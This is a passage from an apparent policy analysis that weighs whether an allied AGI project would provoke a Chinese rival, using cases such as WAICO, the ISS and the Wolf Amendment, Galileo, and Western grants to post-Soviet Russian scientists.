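The public evidence suggests that China competes hard in AI and some Chinese companies want AGI, but the state has not organised a crash programme to get there first. If so, an allied project could still make matters much worse. In response, the Chinese government could take over chips that now serve ordinary customers, merge its leading laboratories, forbid them to publish and stop their researchers from travelling. Any of these steps would be a more reliable sign of a race than a speech. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could be enough to start one, and Chinese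 leaders would find a treaty among allies to build AGI harder to dismiss than talk.

The risk is smaller if Chinese leaders have already decided to race in secret, but it remains because they could devote more of China's economy to the programme. An allied announcement would strengthen the officials who wanted to do so. An allied project would change little only if China were already close to the limit of what it could commit.

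### What a Chinese-led bloc would consist of

China has already begun to organise its own international body. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include ten African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, which matches those regional totals, also includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. None of the founders in Forethought's plan is on that list.

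Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. China's legislature had been the first to ratify the agreement, three days earlier. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

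It is unclear whether the agreement has entered into force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a report on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date it did, but gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two. In early November the Chinese foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation started.

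WAICO's announced aims do not commit its members to building AGI. The agreement calls for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Russian report adds that WAICO will help members share technology, coordinate national strategies and start joint research and education projects. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that China has also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. WAICO could one day host a joint development project, but its members would have to commit much more than they have so far.

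Some of them probably do not want to choose a side. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* describes Brazil's membership as a hedge, since its government is also promoting an AI law modelled on the European Union's and still seeks Western technology and investment. An allied project could force such countries to choose one. Forethought's plan might not, since a country with no frontier developer could accept the plan's limit on training without giving up much and remain in WAICO.

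China has formally left membership in Waico open to the United States too. Shortly before Trump's visit to Shenzhen in November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Like MacAskill's proposal to invite China after the founding, this invitation asks a great power to accept rules that its rival has already written.

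A bloc that wanted to build AGI would also need compute, and recruiting other countries would add little to China's. The Blueprint for middle powers, published in November 2025, puts the US share of the world's AI compute at about 75% and China's at about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. Even if every other country joined China and contributed all its compute, the bloc would have only about a third as much as the United States. A good part of that 10% also belongs to American allies, and much of it runs on American chips.

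China's own chips could change that balance. Nvidia has said that by the end of its 2026 financial year it was effectively shut out of competing for China's data centres, which leaves the market to Chinese suppliers. One of them, Huawei, showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD in Shanghai in July. The system links many chips together, and Huawei says it can train large models. InfoCom reports both companies' statements but no independent test of the system. An allied embargo would give Chinese buyers even more reason to invest in such systems, although it could also deprive the systems' makers of equipment.

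China can already offer its partners open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them and adapt them to a local language, without waiting for a treaty or paying an American company. This could win China users and influence across WAICO's membership. But it would not create a joint project, because the partners would receive a finished model while Chinese companies still decided how to train the next one. China could also stop publishing its best models if it came to see them as weapons.

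### Two rival organisations from the Cold War

In 1971 the Soviet Union and eight other communist states founded Intersputnik, a satellite communications organisation, as an alternative to the American-led Intelsat. The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, but Intelsat weighted members' votes by how much they used the system, which would have given Moscow very little say. Intelsat already had about 80 members, and Intersputnik never came close to it in size. Most countries wanted to telephone North America, Western Europe and Japan, and Intelsat could connect them.

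Intersputnik shows that a rival that has not been shut out of an organisation may still set up its own if the terms of membership seem unfair. But the second organisation need not do much harm. In the year Intersputnik was founded, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to run their emergency hotline over satellites, with one circuit through Intelsat and another through Soviet satellites.

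AI customers, like satellite communications customers, may prefer the supplier that already has the most users and the best products. But a telephone network's value depends on how many people it connects, while an AGI programme could be dangerous even without customers. Intersputnik's small size is therefore reassuring about how a rival AGI project would affect trade and standards, but much less reassuring about the risk of a race.

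The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, is closer to a joint AGI project because its members did research together. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. The Soviet Union and ten other communist states, including China, founded the Dubna institute in 1956. It took over two Soviet laboratories, one with a working particle accelerator and the other with a much larger one under construction. The larger accelerator was the most powerful in the world from 1957, when it began operating, until CERN completed a more powerful one in 1959.

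CERN probably encouraged the Soviet Union to invite other countries to Dubna, but it did not cause the Soviet accelerator programme, which was already under way. A Chinese-led AGI project might likewise start as a national effort and add foreign members later. The number of member countries would then be a poor guide to its capability. Allied governments could also mistake the project for a reaction to their own, when China would have built most of it anyway.

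Chinese scientists also gained experience at Dubna that they kept after China left the institute. The physicist Wang Ganchang led a group there that discovered a new antiparticle in 1959, and he joined China's nuclear weapons programme soon after returning home. China tested its first bomb in 1964. It left Dubna in the mid-1960s, after its alliance with the Soviet Union had broken down.

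## What China did after being kept out of the space station

The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and 11 European countries signed the agreement for the International Space Station (ISS) in January 1998, and its first module reached orbit that November. China never became a partner, and by the end of 2022 it had built its own station, Tiangong. China had decided to build a station before there was an ISS to join, but many people treat Tiangong as a lesson in what happens when a coalition leaves China out. *Çin, Tiengong’a ilk kez yabancı astronot gönderdi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, says China built Tiangong because the United States banned cooperation in space and kept China off the ISS.

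### A plan older than the exclusion

Chinese leaders approved a crewed space programme, Project 921, on 21 September 1992. Its three stages were to put people into orbit, to learn to dock spacecraft and run a small laboratory, and to build a station where crews could live for long periods. Russia had not yet joined the American-led station project.

The United States then tightened its export rules. After Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, the satellites' manufacturers helped investigate the failures. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox alleged in a public report in May 1999 that the manufacturers had given China technical information that improved its missiles, as the website New Space Economy recounts. Congress had already voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites back on the list of controlled munitions, which in practice ended Chinese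 launches of satellites with American parts. A European manufacturer responded by designing a satellite without such parts, and China launched one in 2007.

In the mid-1990s China bought spacecraft technology from Russia and sent two astronauts to train near Moscow. Its Shenzhou capsule, which first carried a person in October 2003, closely resembles Russia's Soyuz. American rules did not stop China from learning from Russia, an ISS partner.

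In October 2007 Li Xueyong, a vice-minister of science and technology, said that China hoped to join the ISS. The timing was bad, because China had shot down one of its own satellites in a weapons test that January. New partners needed the consent of the existing ones, so American opposition was enough to keep China out. China does not seem to have made a formal application, and the refusal has no clear date. Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed in 2009 to start a dialogue on human spaceflight, and the head of NASA visited China in October 2010, but Congress put a stop to this six months later.

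### What the Wolf Amendment forbids and allows

In April 2011 Congress passed a budget law with a clause from Frank Wolf, a Republican representative from Virginia. The clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on any bilateral activity with China or a Chinese-owned company. It also barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors. Wolf worried about technology transfer and wanted to withhold new cooperation until China's human rights record improved.

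NASA had little cooperation with China to stop. According to Federal Times' *NASA's budget prohibits work with, visitors from China* (2011), NASA had one active agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on geodynamics, and suspended it along with some scientific working groups.

Congress has kept the restriction in NASA's budget ever since, but later versions include an exception. The Space Review's *Defanging the Wolf Amendment* quotes the exception proposed for 2020. Under it, NASA may go ahead with an otherwise barred activity if it consults the FBI and certifies that the activity poses no risk of giving China sensitive technology or data and will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. NASA must send the certification to Congress and the FBI at least 30 days in advance.

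Caltech's guidance for staff, *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*, says that multilateral work is also generally allowed. *NASA Restrictions on Funding Activities with China*, from UMBC, a university in Maryland, says that NASA's money can even support Chinese students and visiting researchers in the United States, provided they have no current affiliation with a Chinese university. The amendment made it much harder for the two space agencies to hold the talks that could have ended China's exclusion from the ISS, but it did not create that exclusion, since the ISS was multilateral and had already gone without China for 13 years.

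NASA has cooperated with China where the law allows. It took part in a US-China dialogue on civil space in Beijing in 2015, as *Culberson Will "Vigorously Enforce" Restrictions on NASA-China Relationship* reported. In 2019 it arranged with its Chinese counterpart to observe the Moon landing site of China's Chang'e-4 spacecraft. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, told a panel that year that the amendment had nonetheless in effect prohibited cooperation, because agencies were reluctant to ask for permission and Congress criticised those that tried. Officials sometimes go further than the law requires. In 2013 a NASA centre barred Chinese scientists from an astronomy conference, and Wolf had to explain that his amendment did not apply to individuals.

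Fifteen years on, Congress is more interested in enforcing the restriction than in lifting it. In May 2026 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party accused universities of failing to police it, according to Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026). The committee had searched for papers that credited NASA funding and had Chinese co-authors. It considered some of the projects it questioned to be bilateral in practice, although they were labeled multilateral. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* (2025), a bill that has not become law, would make the annual restriction permanent.

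This history should worry anyone who plans to found an AGI coalition without China and invite it later. Congress could have ended the restriction by leaving it out of a budget, but it never has. In Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that the amendment rules out gradual cooperation because even a small project needs a major change of policy. His opponent, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, replied that China's military is closely involved in its space programme, including in work at leading universities. Both could be right. The restriction may protect American technology and also prevent small projects that might have built trust between the two sides.

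### Tiangong and its guests

China launched Tiangong's core module, Tianhe, on 29 April 2021 and two laboratory modules, Wentian and Mengtian, on 24 July and 31 October 2022. China and the United Nations together chose some of the station's experiments, including projects from institutions in 17 countries, according to Arab News' *China launches Pakistan’s first astronaut on mission to its space station*.

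The first foreign visitor arrived four years after the station was completed. Prothom Alo's *China space station receives Pakistani astronaut on 'historic mission'* reports that Muhammad Zeeshan Ali, a Pakistani air force pilot, boarded on 25 November 2026 under an agreement China and Pakistan signed in February 2025. Smith (2026), in *First Pakistani Astronaut Enroute to Tiangong*, expected him to stay about a week.

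These partners are guests on a Chinese station, whereas the ISS partners built and own different parts of theirs. China also hasn't drawn the established space powers away from the ISS. European astronauts trained with Chinese crews in 2017, but the head of the European Space Agency said in January 2023 that the agency had neither the money nor the political approval to take part in a second station. That may change, because NASA plans to retire the ISS around 2030 and Tiangong could then be the only large government station in orbit.

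### Did exclusion slow China, speed it up or change nothing?

Exclusion may have slowed China, but much of its lag behind the ISS has other causes. As an ISS partner, China could have flown astronauts on long missions in the 2000s and learned from partners who had already solved problems such as recycling air and water. Instead, it did not have a long-term station until 23 years after the first ISS module. But China also started late and was in no hurry. The government approved construction in 2010 and aimed to finish around 2020. The heavy Long March 5 rocket then failed in July 2017 and did not fly again until December 2019, which accounts for most or all of the station's two-year delay past that target.

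Todd Harrison, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a congressional commission in 2019 that the Wolf Amendment was "not slowing China down". That is a reasonable reading of the later record, but it does not settle whether the amendment kept useful technology out of Chinese hands, because China could have succeeded without that technology at greater expense.

Exclusion had little visible effect on the station's timetable, though some believe it sped China up by giving its leaders a reason to pay for self-reliance. The government approved the station seven months before the Wolf Amendment, and China launched its first small laboratory, Tiangong-1, only five months after it, too soon for the amendment to have caused the launch. China also flew only six crewed missions between 2003 and 2016, then none for more than four years, which does not suggest that it was racing.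 It is plausible that exclusion sped up work on components that China could no longer buy.

The last claim is that exclusion changed nothing because China already planned to build a station. This is the best supported of the three, but the plan does not prove that China would have built the station if it had been let into the ISS. Russia also had plans for a new station, and it put the core of that station into the ISS after joining. China might have made a similar choice if the partners had welcomed it in the 1990s, or it might have joined the ISS, learned from it and built Tiangong sooner. We cannot know what it would have done, partly because the Chinese leadership's discussions are not public.

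Exclusion probably had little effect on whether or when China built a station, and more effect on who would control it and who would work there. For a joint AGI project, this weakens both the argument that an allied project would cause a Chinese one and the argument that keeping China out would prevent one.

### Galileo and BeiDou

The European Union tried including China in part of Galileo, the satellite navigation system it was building to avoid depending on America's GPS. The two sides signed a cooperation agreement in October 2003, and China pledged €200 million. A Chinese organisation then joined the body that managed Galileo's development. But China could not use or help design the encrypted signal that Europe was reserving for governments and their security forces.

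China's position in Galileo soon got worse. At the end of 2006 the EU closed the body that China had joined and gave its work to an EU agency in which China had no seat. The private consortium that was supposed to build and run Galileo collapsed the following year. The EU decided to pay for the satellites itself, under purchasing rules that excluded Chinese companies from the main contracts.

China already had a small navigation system, BeiDou, which launched its first satellites in 2000 and covered only China and its surroundings. China began work on a second generation in 2004, less than a year after joining Galileo. In late 2006 it announced that BeiDou would eventually offer an open service to the whole world, and in April 2007 it launched a satellite that used frequencies overlapping those planned for Galileo's encrypted signal. The overlap mattered militarily because in a war neither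 side could easily jam the other's signal without damaging its own. China launched the last satellite of its global system in June 2020, before Europe had completed Galileo.

The decision of 2004 suggests that China was hedging from the start, and not only reacting to Europe's refusal to give it a real say. Losing its seat and contracts probably did push China towards relying on BeiDou. But it already had good reason to hedge, because no major military wants to depend on a foreign government for navigation, and Galileo's encrypted signal was never going to be available to China.

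Including China in only part of the Galileo satellite navigation project gave Europe neither a loyal partner nor a secure lead. China gained contacts and experience from Galileo while it developed its own system. It also bought atomic clocks, which determine how accurate a navigation satellite can be, from a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo. An AGI project that admitted China but excluded it from the most sensitive work would similarly give China access to some of the project's methods and a strong reason to keep its own laboratories going.

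### Why a second AGI project could be more dangerous

In all these cases, China was a large state with its own engineers, money and long-term plans, and outsiders could not stop it from building what it wanted. It could also buy from countries that did not share Washington's view. These conditions largely hold for AI, except that advanced chips are harder to replace than most spacecraft parts.

The comparison fails when we consider what happens if the second project succeeds. Duplicating space stations and navigation systems mostly cost money. Tiangong threatens nobody, and the ISS partners did not have to cut their safety work when China launched Tianhe. They also lost nothing by letting China take ten years to build its station. A second navigation system has military uses, but it also benefits ordinary people, whose phones can find their position more reliably by combining signals from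 GPS, Galileo and BeiDou.

A second AGI project could endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of its system, and the order in which projects finished, and the gap between them, would matter a great deal. China's station came more than two decades after the ISS without giving anyone cause for alarm, whereas the lead in an AGI race might be a few months. If exclusion changed China's pace even slightly, by too little to detect in the history of Tiangong, that could determine how much time an allied project had for safety work. The space station is therefore weak evidence about the danger of provoking a rival, though it does show that a capable outsider may eventually build its own.

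### Two groups for the Moon

Harrison also warned in 2019 that exclusion might lead China to build its own coalition for space exploration. Two years later, China and Russia signed a memorandum on an International Lunar Research Station and published a roadmap for it. Russia is to provide a nuclear power plant. The United States had already launched the Artemis Accords with seven other countries in October 2020. It is now competing with China to land people on the Moon.

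| | Artemis Accords | International Lunar Research Station |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States | China and Russia |
| Latest count | 78 countries, on 28 October 2026 | 16 countries, including China and Russia, and two international organisations, on 21 October 2026 |
| What members take on | Principles for exploring space, such as openness, sharing scientific data and helping those in need | Cooperation on a base on the Moon |

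The Accords' figure comes from VNA's *US welcomes Vietnam’s accession to Artemis Accords on space exploration* (2026), and the station's comes from the Russian space agency Roscosmos, as reported in Interfax's *К российско-китайскому проекту по созданию базы на Луне присоединились 14 стран*. Comparing them directly would exaggerate the American advantage, because a country can sign the Accords without building anything, and signing does not give it a place on a Moon mission. Some of the station's partners may also contribute very little.

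The groups also overlap. In 2024 a Roscosmos official named Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates among the station's partners. The Emirates were a founding signatory of the Accords, and Türkiye signed them in August 2026 (NASA, 2026). Vietnam, the 78th signatory, had joined China's new AI organisation, WAICO, three months earlier. Governments like these evidently see no need to choose between the United States and China when neither asks them to.

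Countries can belong to both lunar groups because membership gives them few secrets to pass on. A joint AGI project could also allow dual membership for countries that only accepted its safety rules or bought its products. It would have to be stricter with countries whose scientists worked on its models, because a state with staff in both an American-led and a Chinese-led laboratory could pass methods from one to the other.

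## What happened when Russia was brought in after 1991

The United States kept China out of the space station but brought in Russia, the heir to its main rival in space. It did so partly because it feared what Russian specialists might otherwise do. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia kept most of its rocket engineers and weapons scientists but could barely pay them. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture. In 1996 the director of Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself after failing to pay his staff for more than five months, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars.

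Western governments paid Russian specialists to do joint civilian work so that they would have less reason to sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. In return, the United States also expected Russia to limit its exports of missile technology. A joint AGI project could try something similar with China by employing some of its best researchers and requiring China to give up frontier training elsewhere as a condition of membership. But specialists can take the money and sell their skills anyway, and a government can accept a condition without enforcing it.

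### The price of a place on the station

In the early 1990s Russia had a contract to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold liquid fuel, and to teach India how to build them. The Los Angeles Times (1993) valued the contract at about $350 million. India wanted the engines to launch satellites, but American officials worried that the technology would also help it build missiles. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian space organisations. The following year the Clinton administration threatened more sanctions if the sale went ahead and offered Russia the prospect of much larger sums if it did not.

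On 2 September 1993 Vice President Al Gore announced that Russia would join the space station and follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to restrict exports that could help others build missiles. The United States would pay Russia $400 million over four years. According to the American Institute of Physics, a December agreement allowed up to ten Space Shuttle flights to Russia's existing station, Mir, where American astronauts would spend a total of 24 months. NASA would learn from Russia's long experience of running stations. The Independent reported that Russian participation was expected to save the United States $2 billion.

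Russia kept part of the Indian contract and also received the American payment, which was worth at least as much as everything it had stood to earn from India. Flight International reported that Russia would still supply seven engines, but not the technology for making them. India planned to develop its own, and first flew one successfully in 2014.

Many Russians still disliked the terms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reports that parliament decided to review the promise to follow the missile guidelines, and that one group accused the country's leaders of trading its interests for American political support. India Environment Portal's *Russia's role raises hopes and fears* reports that Russia's cosmonaut training centre complained that the country would become a "minor player" on a mostly American station and was selling its know-how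 too cheaply. Chinese officials could make the same complaints about a joint AGI project if they joined after others had designed it.

### A condition that became hard to enforce

Between 1994 and 1998, the United States paid Russia about $800 million for work related to the International Space Station, while Russian organisations were helping Iran build ballistic missiles. *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* (Squassoni and Smith, 2005) lists reports that they provided training, laser equipment, guidance systems and engine technology. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld concluded that Russian help had greatly accelerated Iran's missile programme. The following year the chairman of the House Science Committee said that organisations within the Russian Space Agency, NASA's own partner, had been breaking the missile rules.

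Congress responded in March 2000 with the Iran Nonproliferation Act, which barred the US government from paying Russia for work on the station, with a few exceptions such as emergencies that threatened the crew. The president could lift the ban by determining that Russia opposed the spread of these weapons to Iran and was making a sustained effort to prevent it, and that its space agency had transferred nothing forbidden for at least a year. Neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush ever did. The Congressional Research Service (2008) noted a widespread belief that the president could not honestly have certified that Russian organisations had stopped such transfers.

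The United States also came to depend on Russia. In 2001 it cancelled the spacecraft that NASA had planned to use as a lifeboat for the International Space Station. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, astronauts could reach the station only in Russia's Soyuz capsules for more than two years. Russia's obligation to carry Americans without charge was due to expire in April 2006. Without a change in the law, NASA would have had to stop leaving astronauts on the station after a shuttle left.

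A law meant to give the United States power over Russia had become an obstacle to reaching its own station, so Congress allowed NASA to pay Russia until the start of 2012. In September 2008 it extended the permission to July 2016, although Russia had been at war with Georgia the month before and still had not met the original conditions. In 2019 Congress added another five years. By July that year NASA had bought 70 seats on Soyuz for $3.9 billion, almost ten times the payment agreed in 1993, according to an audit by NASA's inspector general reported by TASS, a Russian state news agency.

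Some evidence suggests that the pressure worked before then. Squassoni and Smith report that Russia set up an export control commission in 2001 and gave its export control department enforcement powers in 2002. The head of its space agency also tightened security at many of the organisations under him. Iran's Shahab-3 missile progressed more slowly than American analysts had expected in 1998. But the State Department did not attribute Russia's new export rules directly to the act, and technical problems may have slowed the missile instead.

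The CIA found that Russian organisations were still supplying Iran with missile parts and know-how in 2003. Critics of the act pointed out that the Russian space agency was only one of the bodies involved. The defence and atomic energy ministries had their own dealings with Iran and would not lose money from the station. A condition on Chinese membership of an AGI project could fail in the same way if the laboratories that benefited from the project followed its rules while the army or a private company did not.

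### What the Moscow science centre paid for

Space cooperation reached only some of the specialists whom Western governments worried about. In 1991 the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to use defence money to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme mainly paid for work such as dismantling missiles, bombers and submarines, and improving security at Russian nuclear weapons storage sites. Finding civilian work for scientists was a smaller part of the wider effort.

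Much of that work went through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set it up in 1992, and it opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, usually at the institutes where they already worked. The Scientist's *From Russia, with Labs* describes a staff of about 170 who dealt with thousands of scientists at more than 700 institutes in Russia and six other former Soviet republics. Companies such as Boeing, Bayer and Samsung also used the centre to find Russian researchers. Over two decades, tens of thousands of scientists and engineers took part in its projects.

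Critics objected that this money could help keep weapons institutes running. A scientist with a part-time civilian grant could spend the rest of the week on weapons, and the grant saved the institute part of his salary. In 2007 congressional auditors examined a similar programme run by the US Department of Energy. In the projects they reviewed, more than half of the scientists paid by the programme had never claimed to have weapons expertise. Officials at several institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger staff.

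These findings count against the grants if the aim was to shrink Russia's weapons complex. They count less if the aim was to keep its staff from leaving for Iran, because closing an institute would have put all its specialists on the job market at once. The two aims conflicted, and the grants were better suited to keeping scientists where they were.

The centre lost Moscow's support as Russia recovered. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal in August 2010. The withdrawal took effect in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* says Russia was indifferent to the centre partly because the security services were gaining influence and Russia's nuclear industry was commercially successful. Scientists, who had benefited most from the centre, no longer had enough political influence to protect it.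 The main Nunn-Lugar agreement with Russia expired in 2013, and Russia ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security after it annexed Crimea in 2014.

### What Russian scientists said they would do

The best evidence that the grants worked comes from a survey. In 2002 and 2003, Deborah Yarsike Ball of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber asked 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reports that about a fifth said they would.

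Half of the scientists had received Western grants. According to the Wilson Center's summary, 12% of this group would consider such a move, compared with 25% of those who had applied unsuccessfully or never applied. With about 300 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. (The summary gives the overall figure as 21%, although two equal groups with those rates would average 18.5%.) Russian grants did not have the same effect.

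The gap may partly reflect who received the grants. Scientists with good English, strong publications or friends abroad were probably more likely to win Western money, and also had better alternatives to a job in Iran. Ball and Gerber could not rule this out, as a randomised trial could have, because they compared people after the grants had been awarded. Their survey was also funded through the ISTC programme it was meant to evaluate.

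*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) better separates the effect of grants from the selection of who received them. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. Applicants needed at least three recent publications in leading journals, and the paper compares those who just met this requirement with those who just missed it. The grants more than doubled recipients' publications and kept some from leaving science. They also seem to have reduced emigration, but only from Moscow. A separate grant for research teams seems to have made emigration easier, probably because scientists who kept publishing could still get jobs abroad.

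Ganguli studied basic researchers and emigration in general, so her results do not show whether grants kept weapons experts out of Iran. They do make it more believable that modest payments changed what Russian scientists did when many had almost no other income. They also suggest that supporting researchers can make them more attractive to other employers, including those the sponsor is worried about.

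Ball and Gerber's survey measured intentions, and scientists who would consider a job may never take it. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to become traders or handymen. Some respondents to the survey may also have hidden their willingness to move. The atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many who knew most about nuclear weapons. However, scientists in the sample with experience of weapons research were neither more nor less willing to move than the others.

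Even with an accurate percentage, the danger would be hard to measure, because a single expert can pass on a great deal. In 2011 a former scientist from Chelyabinsk-70, the laboratory whose director had killed himself, was suspected of helping Iran's nuclear programme. He denied it and said his work at the laboratory had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011).

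### What survived the invasion of Ukraine

The International Space Station partnership outlasted the science centre and the Nunn-Lugar programme in Russia. In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment. The new head of Roscosmos said that month that Russia would leave the partnership "after 2024", but in 2023 Russia committed to staying until at least 2028. *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026) reported that Russia agreed in July 2026 to stay until 2030. NASA confirmed in November that the crew exchanges would continue, according to Profile's *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года* (2026).

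Neither side now pays for seats on the other's spacecraft, so American money no longer explains this cooperation. The station's American and Russian segments cannot work independently, and each country needs at least one of its own people aboard. Exchanging seats ensures this even if one side's spacecraft is grounded. Bill Nelson, then head of NASA, told Congress in 2023, "We built it together and we have to operate it together," as SpaceNews reported.

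Air has leaked from a tunnel in the Russian segment for years, and the two agencies still disagree about how serious the danger is. In June 2026, five of the seven crew members sheltered in an American capsule while the other two prepared for repairs. Neither agency can simply overrule the other or leave the problem to its partner.

Cooperation between ordinary scientists has fared much worse. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2026) describes Russian scientists facing prosecution for treason over routine work such as publishing abroad or collaborating with foreign colleagues. Russia's government has kept the cooperation it needs to run the station while making other contact with foreigners dangerous.

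### Why the bargain would be harder with China

In 1993, Russia's cooperation was unusually easy to secure with money because its space programme was close to collapse and the United States could replace the income it would lose from India. China, by contrast, has its own AI companies and compute, and enough money to pay its researchers, so a salary from a joint project would not keep many of them out of Chinese laboratories. Those who returned home could bring back what they had learned, as Wang Ganchang did after working at Dubna.

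China would also have to give up its own frontier training, which matters far more than an export contract. Money alone would probably not make up for that, so the founders would have to offer something China could not easily get by itself, such as advanced chips or a guaranteed share in AGI and in decisions about it.

The United States could enforce its conditions on Russia only while it could do without Russia's cooperation. Yet the station partnership survived the invasion of Ukraine because neither side could do without the other. A joint AGI project would face the same tradeoff. If it could easily run without China, its other members could expel China for cheating, but China would have little reason to trust its place in the project. If the project could not run without China, China's place would be safer, but the other members might have to overlook violations, as Congress did for Russia.

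That dependence would also be hard to maintain. A member of an AGI project might be able to copy the weights and take them home, which Russia cannot do with the American half of the station. The project could divide its data centres and the control of its models between countries, but this would protect the partnership only until one member could train a comparable model alone. China is much closer to being able to do that than Russia was in 1993 to building a replacement for the space station.

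## What a rival member would lawfully learn

Chinese scientists and engineers working in a joint AGI project would lawfully acquire know-how, meaning the methods and practical skill that members learn by doing the work. The other members could expel China, cut off its access and stop its share of the revenue, but they could not take back what its staff had learned. How much the staff learned would depend on the jobs they had done.

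### What the project would know

The table sorts the knowledge an AGI project would hold. The times in the last column are rough judgements because they depend on how fast the field advances.

| Kind of knowledge | How a member would get it | Could the project withhold it? | How long it would stay useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | By receiving a copy | Yes, by guarding them or splitting encrypted pieces among members | Months as the best model, longer as a working tool |
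| Training code (the software that runs the training) | By working on it | Partly, since engineers need to see the parts they work on | A year or two, as the project rewrites it |
| Algorithmic methods | In meetings, or by reading code | Hardly, because people can explain them in conversation | Until someone finds a better method or outsiders discover the same one |
| Data recipes (which data to use, in what mix and order) | By working on the data | Yes, if only a small team handles them | Perhaps a year or two |
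| Chip and cluster engineering | By building or running data centres | Largely, if each member runs its own sites | Several years, less if the hardware changes |
| Failed experiments | From internal records and colleagues | The records, but not the gist | As long as others might try the same idea |
| Safety methods | Mostly because the project chooses to share them | Yes, but members' own models would then be less safe | As long as new models work in similar ways |
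| Personal skill | By doing the work | Only by giving the person a different job | Years, if the person keeps practising |

The weights are the easiest to protect, because people can use a model without holding a copy of it. It is hardest to protect methods, because some fit into a sentence that a colleague could remember after hearing it once, and no security system can prevent that. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks.

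A rival member would learn which experiments had failed, and this would save it time. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas to test, only one of them works, and each test takes a month. If it tests them in random order, it will take five and a half months on average to find the right one. A laboratory that already knows the answer needs one month. A laboratory that knows only that three particular ideas failed would need four months on average. This information would help China more than most countries, because China is short of advanced chips and can less easily spare them for experiments that fail.

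People take their skills from one employer to another without anyone planning it. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks. Developers everywhere adopted the design, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Microsoft and China both gained from the laboratory, and it is hard to say which gained more.

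### A jet engine with a sealed core

The United States has tried letting a partner into a project while keeping the most valuable part closed. In November 1971, America's General Electric (GE) and the French state-owned engine maker Snecma agreed to develop an airliner engine, according to CFM International, the company they founded to sell it. The engine, the CFM56, used the core of GE's engine for the American B-1 bomber. The core, which compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to drive a turbine, is the hardest part of a jet engine to design.

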